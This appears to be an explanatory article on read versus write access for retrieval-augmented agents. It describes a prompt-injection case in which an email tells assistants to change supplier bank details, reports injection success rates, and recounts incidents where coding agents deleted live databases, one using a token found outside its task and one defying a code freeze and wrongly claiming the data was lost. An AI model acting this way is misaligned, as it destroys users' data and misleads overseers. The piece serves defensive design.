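# Retrieval-augmented agents and the separation of read access from write access to document stores

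## How an agent retrieves documents and what its permissions allow

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads them into its context and can call tools over several steps. Companies use such agents to answer questions from their own files, since a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training and rarely includes a company's internal papers. The documents are kept in a document store, such as a shared drive, wiki, mailbox or database. To answer from a store, an agent needs read access, which lets it obtain content without changing what the store holds or who may use it. Write access lets it create, change, move, share or delete anything there. An agent that only needs to read often has both, because the account or key it uses grants both.

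A company help assistant might answer employees' questions from 10,000 internal documents, such as policies, supplier emails and support tickets. Staff write the policies, but suppliers write the emails and customers write much of the text in the tickets, so a good part of what the assistant reads comes from outside the company.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose Maria, who works in purchasing, asks whether the company can still return some laptops with faulty hinges. The simplest design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches once and then answers. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The system converts Maria's question q into a list of numbers and compares it with the list it has computed for each document. It puts the k best matches into the prompt with the question, where k is a small number that the designer chooses.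 The model produces the answer y = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ), where G is the model and d₁, …, dₖ are the retrieved documents.

A single search may well not answer Maria's question. The best match is probably the returns policy, which might only refer the reader to each supplier's terms. An agent can then search for the laptop supplier, find an email that gives a limit of 60 days, and search the tickets for the delivery date. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop. At step t the agent has a working memory Mₜ, which at first holds only the question. The model chooses whether to retrieve, reason, call another tool or stop. If it retrieves, the agent adds the returned text oₜ to its memory, so that Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}, and the next choice depends on Mₜ₊₁. The model must stop within a fixed number of steps, and it then writes the answer from everything it has collected.

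The model writes later search queries based on what it has read so far. This helps because a user's own words often make a poor query, as Du (2026) explains in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log, which may not resemble the question. But a passage retrieved at step 1 can also influence a tool call at step 3. A misleading document can therefore lead an agent to take a wrong action, as well as give a wrong answer as in one-shot RAG. The model that Mishra and colleagues use doesn't restrict what a tool does, so looking up an order and deleting a file both count as tool calls.

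### How the search ranks passages

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings is to take the cosine of the angle between them, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for lists that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If Maria's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on returning defective equipment has (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, even if the two texts share few words. A passage on parental leave at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The score measures only closeness of meaning, so a forged returns policy can rank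 as high as the real one.

Keyword search matches the words themselves. For every word, the index lists the passages that contain it, and a formula ranks the matches. One widely used formula, BM25, gives a passage more points each time a search word occurs in it, but each repetition adds less than the last. It gives rare words more weight than common ones and lowers the scores of long passages, which are more likely to contain a search word simply because they are long. Keyword search works well for text such as order numbers, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. According to Du, embedding search remains the default for agents, and developers often add BM25 and filters on dates or tags.

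### What lasts after the session

The assistant usually searches an index, a searchable copy derived from the store. The index holds text, keywords or embeddings. A process called ingestion reads the store and writes the index. The connector is the software through which the agent reaches the store or the index. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces its next output: its instructions, Maria's question and the passages retrieved so far. Du treats the context window as the agent's working memory and stresses its limits. Enlarging it has limited benefit because models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material from the beginning or end.

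| Component | In the help assistant | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | The drive, mailbox and ticket system with the 10,000 originals | Persists, including any edit that the agent made |
| Index | Embeddings and word lists for passages from those documents | Persists until ingestion updates it |
| Connector | The software that carries searches and requests for documents | Stays installed; its credential may stay valid, and it may keep some results in a cache |
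| Context window | Instructions, question, retrieved passages | Disappears, unless the application saves the conversation |

A false statement that exists only in Maria's context misleads only Maria. If the agent writes it into the store, ingestion can copy it into the index, and retrieval can then bring it into anyone's context.

### Connectors, tokens and scopes

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools and data to AI applications. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that Anthropic counts ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. MCP's main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate such counts, but the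 standard is clearly in wide use.

To search, the model outputs a tool name and arguments, which the application sends to the server. The sample request in the announcement calls a tool named "search" with the search term "otters" and includes the protocol version and the name of the client program. A request to overwrite a file would have the same form, with a different tool name and arguments.

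Whether the request succeeds depends on the credential, which is the token, key or account that a store checks before it allows an operation. A credential's scope is the set of operations and documents it covers. MCP uses access tokens, which are strings that an authorization server issues, often after a user has agreed, and that the client attaches to every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives examples of how the server responds. A request without a token gets error 401 and the scope that the client should ask for, here "files:read". A token with that scope lets the client read. If the client then tries to change a file, the server returns error 403 with the reason "insufficient_scope" and the missing scope, "files:write".

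The server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this server, and that its scope covers the operation. It doesn't check why the model made the request. The model may have made it because Maria asked, because it misread a policy, or because it followed an instruction in an email, and the request looks the same in each case. So a line in the assistant's instructions such as "never edit documents" may well influence the model, but it has no effect on what the store accepts. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes capabilities, which are similar to these tokens. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as proof "that the presenter is authorized to have access to the object".

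An agent that starts with a read-only token may also gain write access later. After a 403 error, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a client acting for a user request a new token that covers the old scopes plus the missing one. If Maria approves the request, her read-only assistant can then edit documents. A client acting on its own behalf may also request a new token, or it may stop. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment, with whatever rights they carry. The client's token is valid only for the MCP server, so a server that fetches documents from a separate store needs another credential for that store, which may grant broader rights than the client's token.

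### Whose rights the agent uses

Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and so the unit of accountability. Someone has to decide which principal the help assistant is.

The agent could act as Maria, with all her rights. It would then find only documents she may read, as the company wants. But it could also edit, share and delete whatever she can, which may be a lot for someone who has worked there for ten years. The store's log would record the agent's edits under her name.

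Many developers will find it easier to set up a shared service account, which the assistant uses for every employee's request and other programs may use too. Because the assistant serves everyone, this account tends to need read access to all 10,000 documents. The store then cannot apply different permissions to Maria and an intern, so another component, such as a permission filter on the search results, has to keep the salary files from the intern. The log records the account but not which employee asked. If the account can also write, any employee's question could trigger an edit anywhere in the store.

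The third option is to give the agent its own identity. An administrator can then let it read policies and tickets, keep it out of the personnel folder, and withdraw its access without locking out anyone else. The log also shows which changes the agent made. But with a separate identity alone, the agent still has the same access whether Maria or the intern is using it. Each request must also identify the employee, and the store must allow an operation only if the agent's and the employee's permissions both cover it. A "files:read" token that Maria approves for the assistant can come close to this, because it lets the assistant read what she may read but edit nothing, even though she can edit.

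### Hostile documents and the two tokens

The model receives its instructions and the retrieved passages as text in the same context. Prompt injection is text in retrieved content that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A supplier's email might contain, below the signature, a line that tells AI assistants to replace the bank details on the company's supplier list. Poisoning means placing false or manipulative documents where an agent will retrieve them. A poisoned document need not contain any instruction; a fake returns policy with a 90-day limit is enough to give Maria a wrong answer. Arzanipour and colleagues locate the threat to the document collection at the step where the system computes embeddings for the documents, which can be long before anyone asks the question. The attacker may not need an account with the company, since anybody can send it an email.

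The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) treats authentication and authorization as still necessary around MCP, but warns that established defences do not adequately address the new risks of agentic systems. Access controls can limit the consequences of a model treating what it retrieves as true, but they do not stop it from doing so. Limiting consequences is the idea behind least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated for computer systems in general. It holds that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege.

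The help assistant needs only a token with "files:read" to answer questions. It can then search all 10,000 documents, open the supplier's email and quote it to Maria. Suppose the model acts on the false line about the bank details and tries to edit the supplier list. The server returns error 403 and the list stays unchanged, unless Maria approves the wider scope that the client may then request. If the token also includes "files:write", the edit succeeds. The false account number is then in an official company document, and an employee who asks next month where to pay the supplier will get that number.

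The model made the same mistake both times, and its searches were equally good because searching needs only read access. With the read-only token, the assistant might still tell Maria that the supplier has changed banks, and she might believe it.

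## What counts as reading and what counts as writing

Developers choose scope names such as "files:read" and "files:write", and the names don't settle what a permitted operation does to the store. An exact definition has to start from the store itself. Think of an operation as a function f that takes the store's present state S and a request r, and returns a result y and a new state S′:

f(S, r) = (y, S′)

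The operation is a read if S′ = S, and a write otherwise. When the help assistant fetches the returns policy for Maria, y is the text of the policy and the store does not change. When it changes the limit in the policy from 60 days to 90, y may be only a confirmation, but S′ differs from S by one number. Reassigning a ticket is a write even if the tool also returns the ticket's text.

The definition applies to one operation at a time, so a delete command counts as a read if the file is already gone, because nothing changes. That is not a reason to give an agent the delete tool. A tool as a whole is read-only if S′ = S for every state of the store and every request the tool accepts.

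Whether an operation counts as a read or a write also depends on what S includes. A store holds contents, metadata such as titles and unread marks, sharing permissions, and logs. It may also hold session settings, such as the time zone that a database connection uses until it closes. Suppose the assistant searches for "laptop returns" and the store adds a line to its log. The search is a write if S includes the log, and a read if S covers only contents, metadata and permissions. If S included every bit on the disk, almost no operation would count as a read. Even declaring a database transaction read-only "does not prevent all writes to disk", according to the *SET TRANSACTION* page of the PostgreSQL documentation.

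### Requests whose names mislead

Programs fetch web pages with GET requests and usually submit data with POST requests. The web's protocol, HTTP, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the request is not intended to change anything on the server. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that the application has to implement safety correctly, because web server software such as Apache or Nginx cannot enforce it. If a ticket system closes ticket 7 whenever it receives a GET request for an address ending in "/close?id=7", that request is a write, and an agent limited to GET requests could close the ticket by following a link.

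The request type can also make a read look like a write. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) explain in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that many applications send long searches by POST because web addresses have practical length limits and are more likely to be logged than request bodies. Such a POST may change nothing, but nobody can tell that without knowing how the server handles it. The new QUERY type carries a search in the body of the request and marks it as safe.

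Unlike the state-based definition, HTTP's "safe" concerns what the client requests or expects. A server may answer a QUERY by creating a new web address that holds the results, and the request is still safe with regard to the resource it searched. An early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, accepted that a GET can have side effects and emphasized whether the user had asked for them. This seems a fair way to divide blame between a browser and a server, but it is less useful for deciding what an agent may do, since ticket 7 is closed whether or not the agent asked for that.

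A database query that begins with SELECT normally retrieves rows of data, but many databases also let it call functions that can change data. For example, "SELECT close_old_tickets()" might return a single number and close a hundred tickets. A filter that admits every query beginning with SELECT would let this write through.

### Changes outside the text

Many mail programs clear a message's unread mark when someone opens it, which changes the metadata but not the text. In a mailbox that the purchasing team shares, a colleague may then skip a supplier's email because it looks as if someone has dealt with it. Opening a message doesn't have to clear the mark. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI agents can do under different permission settings, treats reading a message and clearing its unread mark as separate outcomes, and the first must leave the mark in place.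 For message queues, its outcomes include a read that does change something, because the reader obtains a new message that is then added to that reader's list of pending work.

An operation can be a write even if it leaves the body of a document unchanged. Changing who may see a document is a write because it changes the permissions. Restoring a document from the trash is a write for a similar reason. An old returns policy comes back with the same text, but employees can now find it again. Adding a comment is also a write, because it adds text to the store that colleagues will read and that ingestion may copy into the index.

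Whether exporting a copy counts as a read or a write depends on where the copy goes. If the store converts the returns policy to a PDF and sends it to the assistant, the operation is a read because the store is unchanged. If the export tool saves the PDF in the same drive, the operation is a write because it creates a document there. The first kind of export can still cause harm, because the store's permissions no longer protect the copy.

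The remaining question is whether S includes the log. In a discussion of HTTP's wording, Rose noted that one could easily take "state-changing side effects" to include logs. On that reading, a company would have to stop recording its assistant's searches to make the assistant read-only, and would then have trouble finding out what the assistant had done. It makes more sense to leave logs out of S unless an agent can retrieve them. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested that case by writing an agent's own log lines back into the history from which a model maintained the agent's memory. Over three rounds, the model created 171 permission records that cited nothing but those lines, against 4 in a control with neutral text. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, and writing the lines back only once had no effect. Even so, the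 log belongs in S here because the agent learned from it.

### The powers inside "write"

Chen and colleagues list 14 outcomes for shared documents such as those in Google Docs. Two, reading the text and exporting a PDF, leave the document unchanged. The other 12 change something, though rarely the text.

| What changes | Outcomes in the study | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Replace a passage; return a paragraph to an earlier version | Title and permissions |
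| Comments | Add a comment; resolve a comment | The document's text |
| Existence | Create a document; move it to the trash; restore it; delete it permanently | Other documents |
| Access | Let one more person read; let anyone read without logging in; remove a reader; transfer ownership | The document's text |

Only two of the 12 change existing text. An administrator who grants "write" so that the assistant can correct typos may also let it publish the salary files or transfer them to a new owner.

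Permission systems divide these powers differently. *Cedar* (2024), which presents a language for writing access rules, includes an example modelled on a shared drive, with separate actions for reading a document, writing to it, sharing it, changing its owner and creating one in a folder. Google Drive's permissions were coarser when *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) examined them. An app could ask to "view" a user's files or to "view and manage" them, where "manage" is about as vague as "write", and there was a matching pair of permissions for metadata.

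Sorting tools by topic doesn't separate reads from writes either. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking AI agents in simulated applications, groups six sharing tools together in its imitation of Google Docs. Five of them change who has access, and the sixth only lists who has it. If an administrator enables the whole group so that the assistant can answer "Who can see this file?", the assistant also gets the five write tools.

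Operations on an index need to be classified as reads or writes separately from operations on the document store, because the index has its own state. Chen and colleagues list eight outcomes for knowledge indexes, and only one of them is a query. The rest create or delete a collection, insert, update or remove a record, or change who may search. An agent that can insert records could make a false returns policy retrievable without changing any document in the drive.

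### Settings compared with what agents could do

Chen and colleagues built a list of 599 outcomes, from reading a credentials file to deploying software, and asked which of them an agent could bring about under a given setting. They studied three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group that could produce it from among the assistant, the user who approves requests and, in some configurations, a second model that reviews them. They inspected the source code and ran the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data.

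Two numbers summarise each configuration. System Authority, v, is the share of the 599 outcomes that the configuration makes possible. Authority Separation, m̄, is the size of the smallest group that can produce an outcome, averaged over the possible outcomes. In the two Codex modes with a reviewer, 597 outcomes were possible. The assistant could produce 318 of them alone and needed the reviewer for 279, so v = 597/599 ≈ 0.997 and m̄ = (318 + 2 × 279)/597 ≈ 1.467. In Full Access mode, the assistant could produce all 599 alone, so both numbers were 1. This mode made only two more outcomes possible, but the assistant no longer needed the reviewer for the 279 that had required one.

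Only changing a password and activating a user group were missing from the reviewed modes. All 14 document outcomes were therefore possible in every Codex mode if the agent already had the necessary credentials. In Full Access, permanent deletion and transfer of ownership required no approval.

The names of the modes were a poor guide to what the agent could do. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the built-in file editor on ordinary files, but still lets it use the shell, which can run almost any program, including ones that edit files. Plan mode and the ordinary Build mode allowed the same 537 outcomes. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of allowed outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

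Codex's reviewing model runs under a profile described as read-only, but could still produce 134 outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 were reads in the first round of tests, but 27 changed something, mostly settings of an open shell or terminal. In one case the reviewer used an already open database connection to discard changes awaiting confirmation. The profile blocked ordinary attempts to write files but did not protect the pending database changes.

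The study measures which actions are possible but not how often agents take them. It also weights all outcomes equally, so deleting a document counts as much as resolving a comment. A help assistant with one search tool has far fewer ways to act than a coding agent with a shell. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a setting's name is not enough to determine whether an agent can write.

### Which writes do the most harm

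*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions into classes, such as read-only inspection, local reversible edits and changes that are hard to reverse, and stating the required permission and recovery route for each. It argues that a single level of autonomy would lump together the trivial and consequential actions that the same agent can perform. Changes to a document store can be ranked roughly from least to most serious: appending, editing, overwriting, deleting and changing permissions.

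| Write | Can someone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Append: add a comment or a new ticket | Usually, by removing the addition, since the older text is intact | People who follow the document or ticket queue |
| Edit: change 60 days to 90 | Yes, if the store keeps versions and someone knows which one is right | Perhaps nobody, because the document looks normal |
| Overwrite: replace the whole policy | Only from a saved version or a backup | Probably anyone who knows the old policy |
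| Delete: remove the policy | From the trash for a time, then only from a backup | People who look for that document, but perhaps not those who rely on search |
| Change permissions: make the salary files public | The setting, yes; copies that outsiders have made, no | The owner, if the store sends an alert or someone checks |

The order is only a default. Adding a comment with false bank details can do more harm than deleting last year's canteen menu. It also matters whose document the agent changes. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting.

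Small changes can be the hardest to repair, because someone has to notice a problem before they have a reason to check the version history. A missing policy may lead to a complaint within a day, but a policy with one wrong number can mislead people for months. By then the company may have refused valid returns or accepted invalid ones, and restoring the old text won't reverse those decisions.

Permission changes come last because their effects can extend beyond the store. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, removing a user's access to a code repository or chat channel must make new attempts to read fail, but copies the user has already downloaded remain. Transferring ownership creates a different problem. In the *Cedar* example, a document's owner can transfer ownership, so a former owner may need the new owner's cooperation to get the document back.

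### When another process does the writing

Suppose the help assistant has no edit tool and its token covers only "files:read". The application saves every answer as a ticket, and ingestion adds new tickets to the index overnight. On Monday the assistant wrongly tells Maria that the company has 90 days to return the laptops. On Tuesday the intern asks the same question, and the search returns Monday's answer.

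An indirect write is a change to a store made by another process that saves an agent's output. Suppose an assistant queries a ticket system. Its operation is f(S, r) = (y, S), which is a read because request r returns y and leaves the store's state S unchanged. The model then composes an answer a from y, and an application sends a to the ticket system in a new request r′, which changes the state from S to S′. The ticket system accepts r′ because the application uses its own credential and has permission to create tickets. Checking the assistant's token would not reveal a problem, because r′ did not use that token.

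Chen and colleagues include a related case from software delivery. An agent edits a file that specifies which release of a program should run, and a separate, authorised process reads the file and installs that release. The agent sends no installation command, but they count the installation as something it can bring about. This agent needs permission to edit a file, whereas the help assistant only has to answer a question.

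If Maria reads the answer and pastes it into the returns policy herself, the change is hers, because she could have checked the supplier's email and refused. The distinction matters less if employees paste answers without reading them, but a person who can refuse is still a different safeguard from a program that saves everything. To find indirect writes, a company has to trace where the assistant's words go after Maria has read them, including saved conversations, automatic summaries and any log that records the text of its searches.

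### A working definition of read-only

An agent has read-only access to a store if nothing it can do with its tools and credentials changes the store's documents, their metadata or their permissions. Documents include comments and unsaved or pending edits. Changes to access logs, caches and session settings do not count, unless an agent can retrieve them as information or they affect what other people find or may do.

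The definition covers every route to the store, so removing the edit button does not prevent a change that the agent can also make through a shell. A label on a tool, such as an MCP annotation that marks it as read-only, is a claim about π and may be false. The definition applies separately to the index.

An agent can pass this test and still write indirectly, so indirect writes need to be stated separately. The help assistant, for example, is read-only on the drive if "files:read" permits only reading files, but it writes indirectly to the ticket system as long as the application saves its answers as tickets.

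## The argument for denying write access to agents that retrieve

An agent that only has to answer questions should have no means of changing the documents it reads. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. An agent sometimes makes mistakes or follows instructions in the text it retrieves.
2. When it does, its credentials limit the harm, and its instructions do not.
3. Damage to a document store outlasts the session and reaches everyone who reads the store later.
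4. Most retrieval tasks need no write access.

The argument doesn't require agents to fail often. Let p be the probability that an agent attempts a harmful write during a task, and L the loss if the store accepts it. Let b be the benefit that write access brings to the task, and c the cost per task of maintaining a narrower credential. Denying write access is worthwhile if

pL > b + c

When Maria asks about returning laptops, b is zero because the answer requires no edit. The cost c is small because one read-only token serves thousands of questions. Suppose c is one cent and a false account number on the supplier list would cost the company €20,000. Denying write access then pays off if the assistant would attempt such an edit more than once in two million questions.

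### How often injected instructions succeed

Developers publish prompt-injection rates in system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. A rate is the share of attacks that succeed once a hostile text has reached the agent. A company's probability of suffering a breach also depends on how many hostile texts reach its agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, has repeated it several times since. The *Beam Model Technical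 Report* (2026) lists data destruction among the attackers' goals and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among Gray Swan's partners, so these developers had some part in the test.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a fixed set of attacks, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in total. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, according to TechFeed. An attacker who adapts to the model can do much better. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, 0.5% of attempts from the fixed set succeeded, but Gray Swan's adaptive attack software succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code. Added safeguards reduced that to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

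An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the agent. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks hidden in content that the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time. A help assistant that reads suppliers' emails is exposed to hidden attacks.

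An attacker can send more than one email, so the table also includes results for repeated attempts. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat. Only the last two rows use the same test.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
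| Opus 4.6, writing code | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8, fixed set | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, fixed set | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the success rate of one attempt. For Opus 4.5 this gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rate after 100 was 63%. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others are breached quickly, so an average rate doesn't reliably predict how one company's assistant would do.

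The best objection to the first premise is that models are becoming harder to inject. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, an attacker who combined many techniques succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5, and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, if those scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios being vulnerable.

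A lower attack success rate reduces p but doesn't increase b. Suppose 500 hostile passages reach the help assistant in a year. A success rate of 0.2% would mean one successful attack a year on average, and a rate of 3.77% would mean about 19. A read-only token would block the edit in all of those attacks, and the company loses nothing by using one if the assistant never needed to edit.

An agent that resists injection can still make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and it covers only one type of mistake. An assistant could stay within its target and still wrongly change the returns policy to match an outdated email.

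### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent running Opus 4.6, the model with the perfect score in the coding test, deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's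 server deleted the volume that held the live customer data in nine seconds.

When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of what caused its action. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. A better rule might have influenced the model, but Railway's server would still have accepted the request if the agent had sent it, because the server checked only the token.

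Crane complained that every Railway token had blanket authority. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a token could cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have protected the live database. Crane was still partly right, because these levels restrict where a token works rather than which operations it allows. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

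Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared with it. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also had disaster backups at another site. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and that he and Railway's CEO both said the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which matches Crane's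 first post but not the later accounts.

Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups.

### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a ban on changes, and according to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the test and live versions of the app shared one database, and the agent had write access to it.

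The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he restored it anyway. A Replit executive told IT Brew that the database had snapshots, which a user could restore with one click, and that the agent had hallucinated the problem. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described how to undo database changes. SaaStr's account blames the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. All sides accept that Lemkin got the data back, and the dispute is mostly about who should have known that recovery was possible.

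Replit separated the test database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, but it can still answer questions about live data by reading a read-only replica. It can also redesign the tables in the test database, and Replit applies those changes to the live database when the user publishes the app and approves them.

### What carries over to document search

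Both incidents involved databases and infrastructure, and neither agent was searching documents to answer a question. Neither incident shows how often a help assistant would delete a file. An assistant with one search tool can't look through a disk for forgotten tokens. Many document stores also keep deleted files in a trash folder for a while.

How the servers authorized requests does carry over to document stores. In both cases the user had given the agent written rules, but the credential allowed more than the rules did, and the server enforced only the credential's limits. Crane meant his token for web domains, but that didn't limit what it could do. A document store would likewise let the help assistant do anything its token permitted, whatever the token was meant for.

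*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a report by the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo, describes a case closer to a retrieval task. The customer asked an agent to analyse a connection error, which requires only reading, and says that it deleted the database and its disk. Nobody has confirmed this account, and a similar complaint, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), was a false alarm. In that case, Railway's support bot pointed out that the agent had only prepared the deletion for review, and the user's screenshots showed that the changes had been discarded.

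### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an older version of the problem. A compiler on a computer shared by many customers had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

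The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties. It served the user by using permissions from the computer's operator, and it had no way to specify whose authority a particular write should use. A help assistant with write access is in the same position. A supplier can't edit the company's supplier list, but an assistant that follows the email about new bank details makes the change with its own permissions.

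Having the assistant act with Maria's permissions doesn't solve this. If she may edit the supplier list, the email's author can exploit her permission instead. Hardy's remedy was the capability, the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. Anyone who names a file for the program to write to must also supply a ticket for writing to it, and a supplier has none. This is hard to apply to a language model because Maria's question and the supplier's email arrive in the same context, and the model composes its request from both. Removing write access is cruder, but it works even if nobody can tell whose wishes a request reflects.

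### Whether human approval is enough

Human review, like credentials, could limit harm. If Maria had to approve every edit before it happened and always noticed a bad one, the second premise would be wrong.

Approval steps protect data only on the routes that require them. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway's dashboard prompted users to confirm certain deletions. But the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, which required no confirmation.

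People also approve the wrong things. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer found two volumes attached at the same location and mistakenly deleted the one with the live data, as the customer explains in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). The customer had chosen the operation and knew why it was necessary. Somebody who approves an agent's request often knows less, perhaps only a file name and a one-line reason.

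An approval step makes sense when the agent needs to write. Answering a question about laptop returns doesn't require writing, so each request to edit a document gives Maria a chance to click "yes" by mistake and no benefit if she correctly refuses.

### How long the damage lasts, and whether backups are enough

Unlike a wrong answer to Maria, a wrong edit keeps misleading people until somebody corrects it. If 40 employees a month consult the returns policy and the error lasts three months, they read it 120 times. Other agents may also retrieve the error and can repeat it in other documents in the store. In the PocketOS case, the harm reached people who were trying to collect a car and had never heard of the company.

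Backups are a serious objection to this premise, since they may make L small enough to accept. They only help, though, if someone notices the damage before the last good copy is deleted. PocketOS and SaaStr both recovered their data, but they had noticed the loss almost at once because the whole database was missing. A changed number can go unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its backups. Railway, for example, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its documentation. If an agent changes a supplier's account number on January 1 and somebody notices on April 15, the oldest remaining backup dates from mid-January at the earliest, so every copy contains the false number.

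Restoring an old copy also discards the changes made since. When Crane restored the three-month-old backup, newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system still had them and kept billing them. A document store with a version history for each file avoids most of this problem, because an administrator can restore one policy without touching the others.

The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to know how to use it. Railway's support staff told antjanlaban that the deletion was permanent, but two weeks later the company recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of request. Even with the new delay, a customer reports in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) that they couldn't access the data on a development volume they had deleted by mistake, although the volume was still listed with a future deletion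 date.

### Whether retrieval tasks need write access

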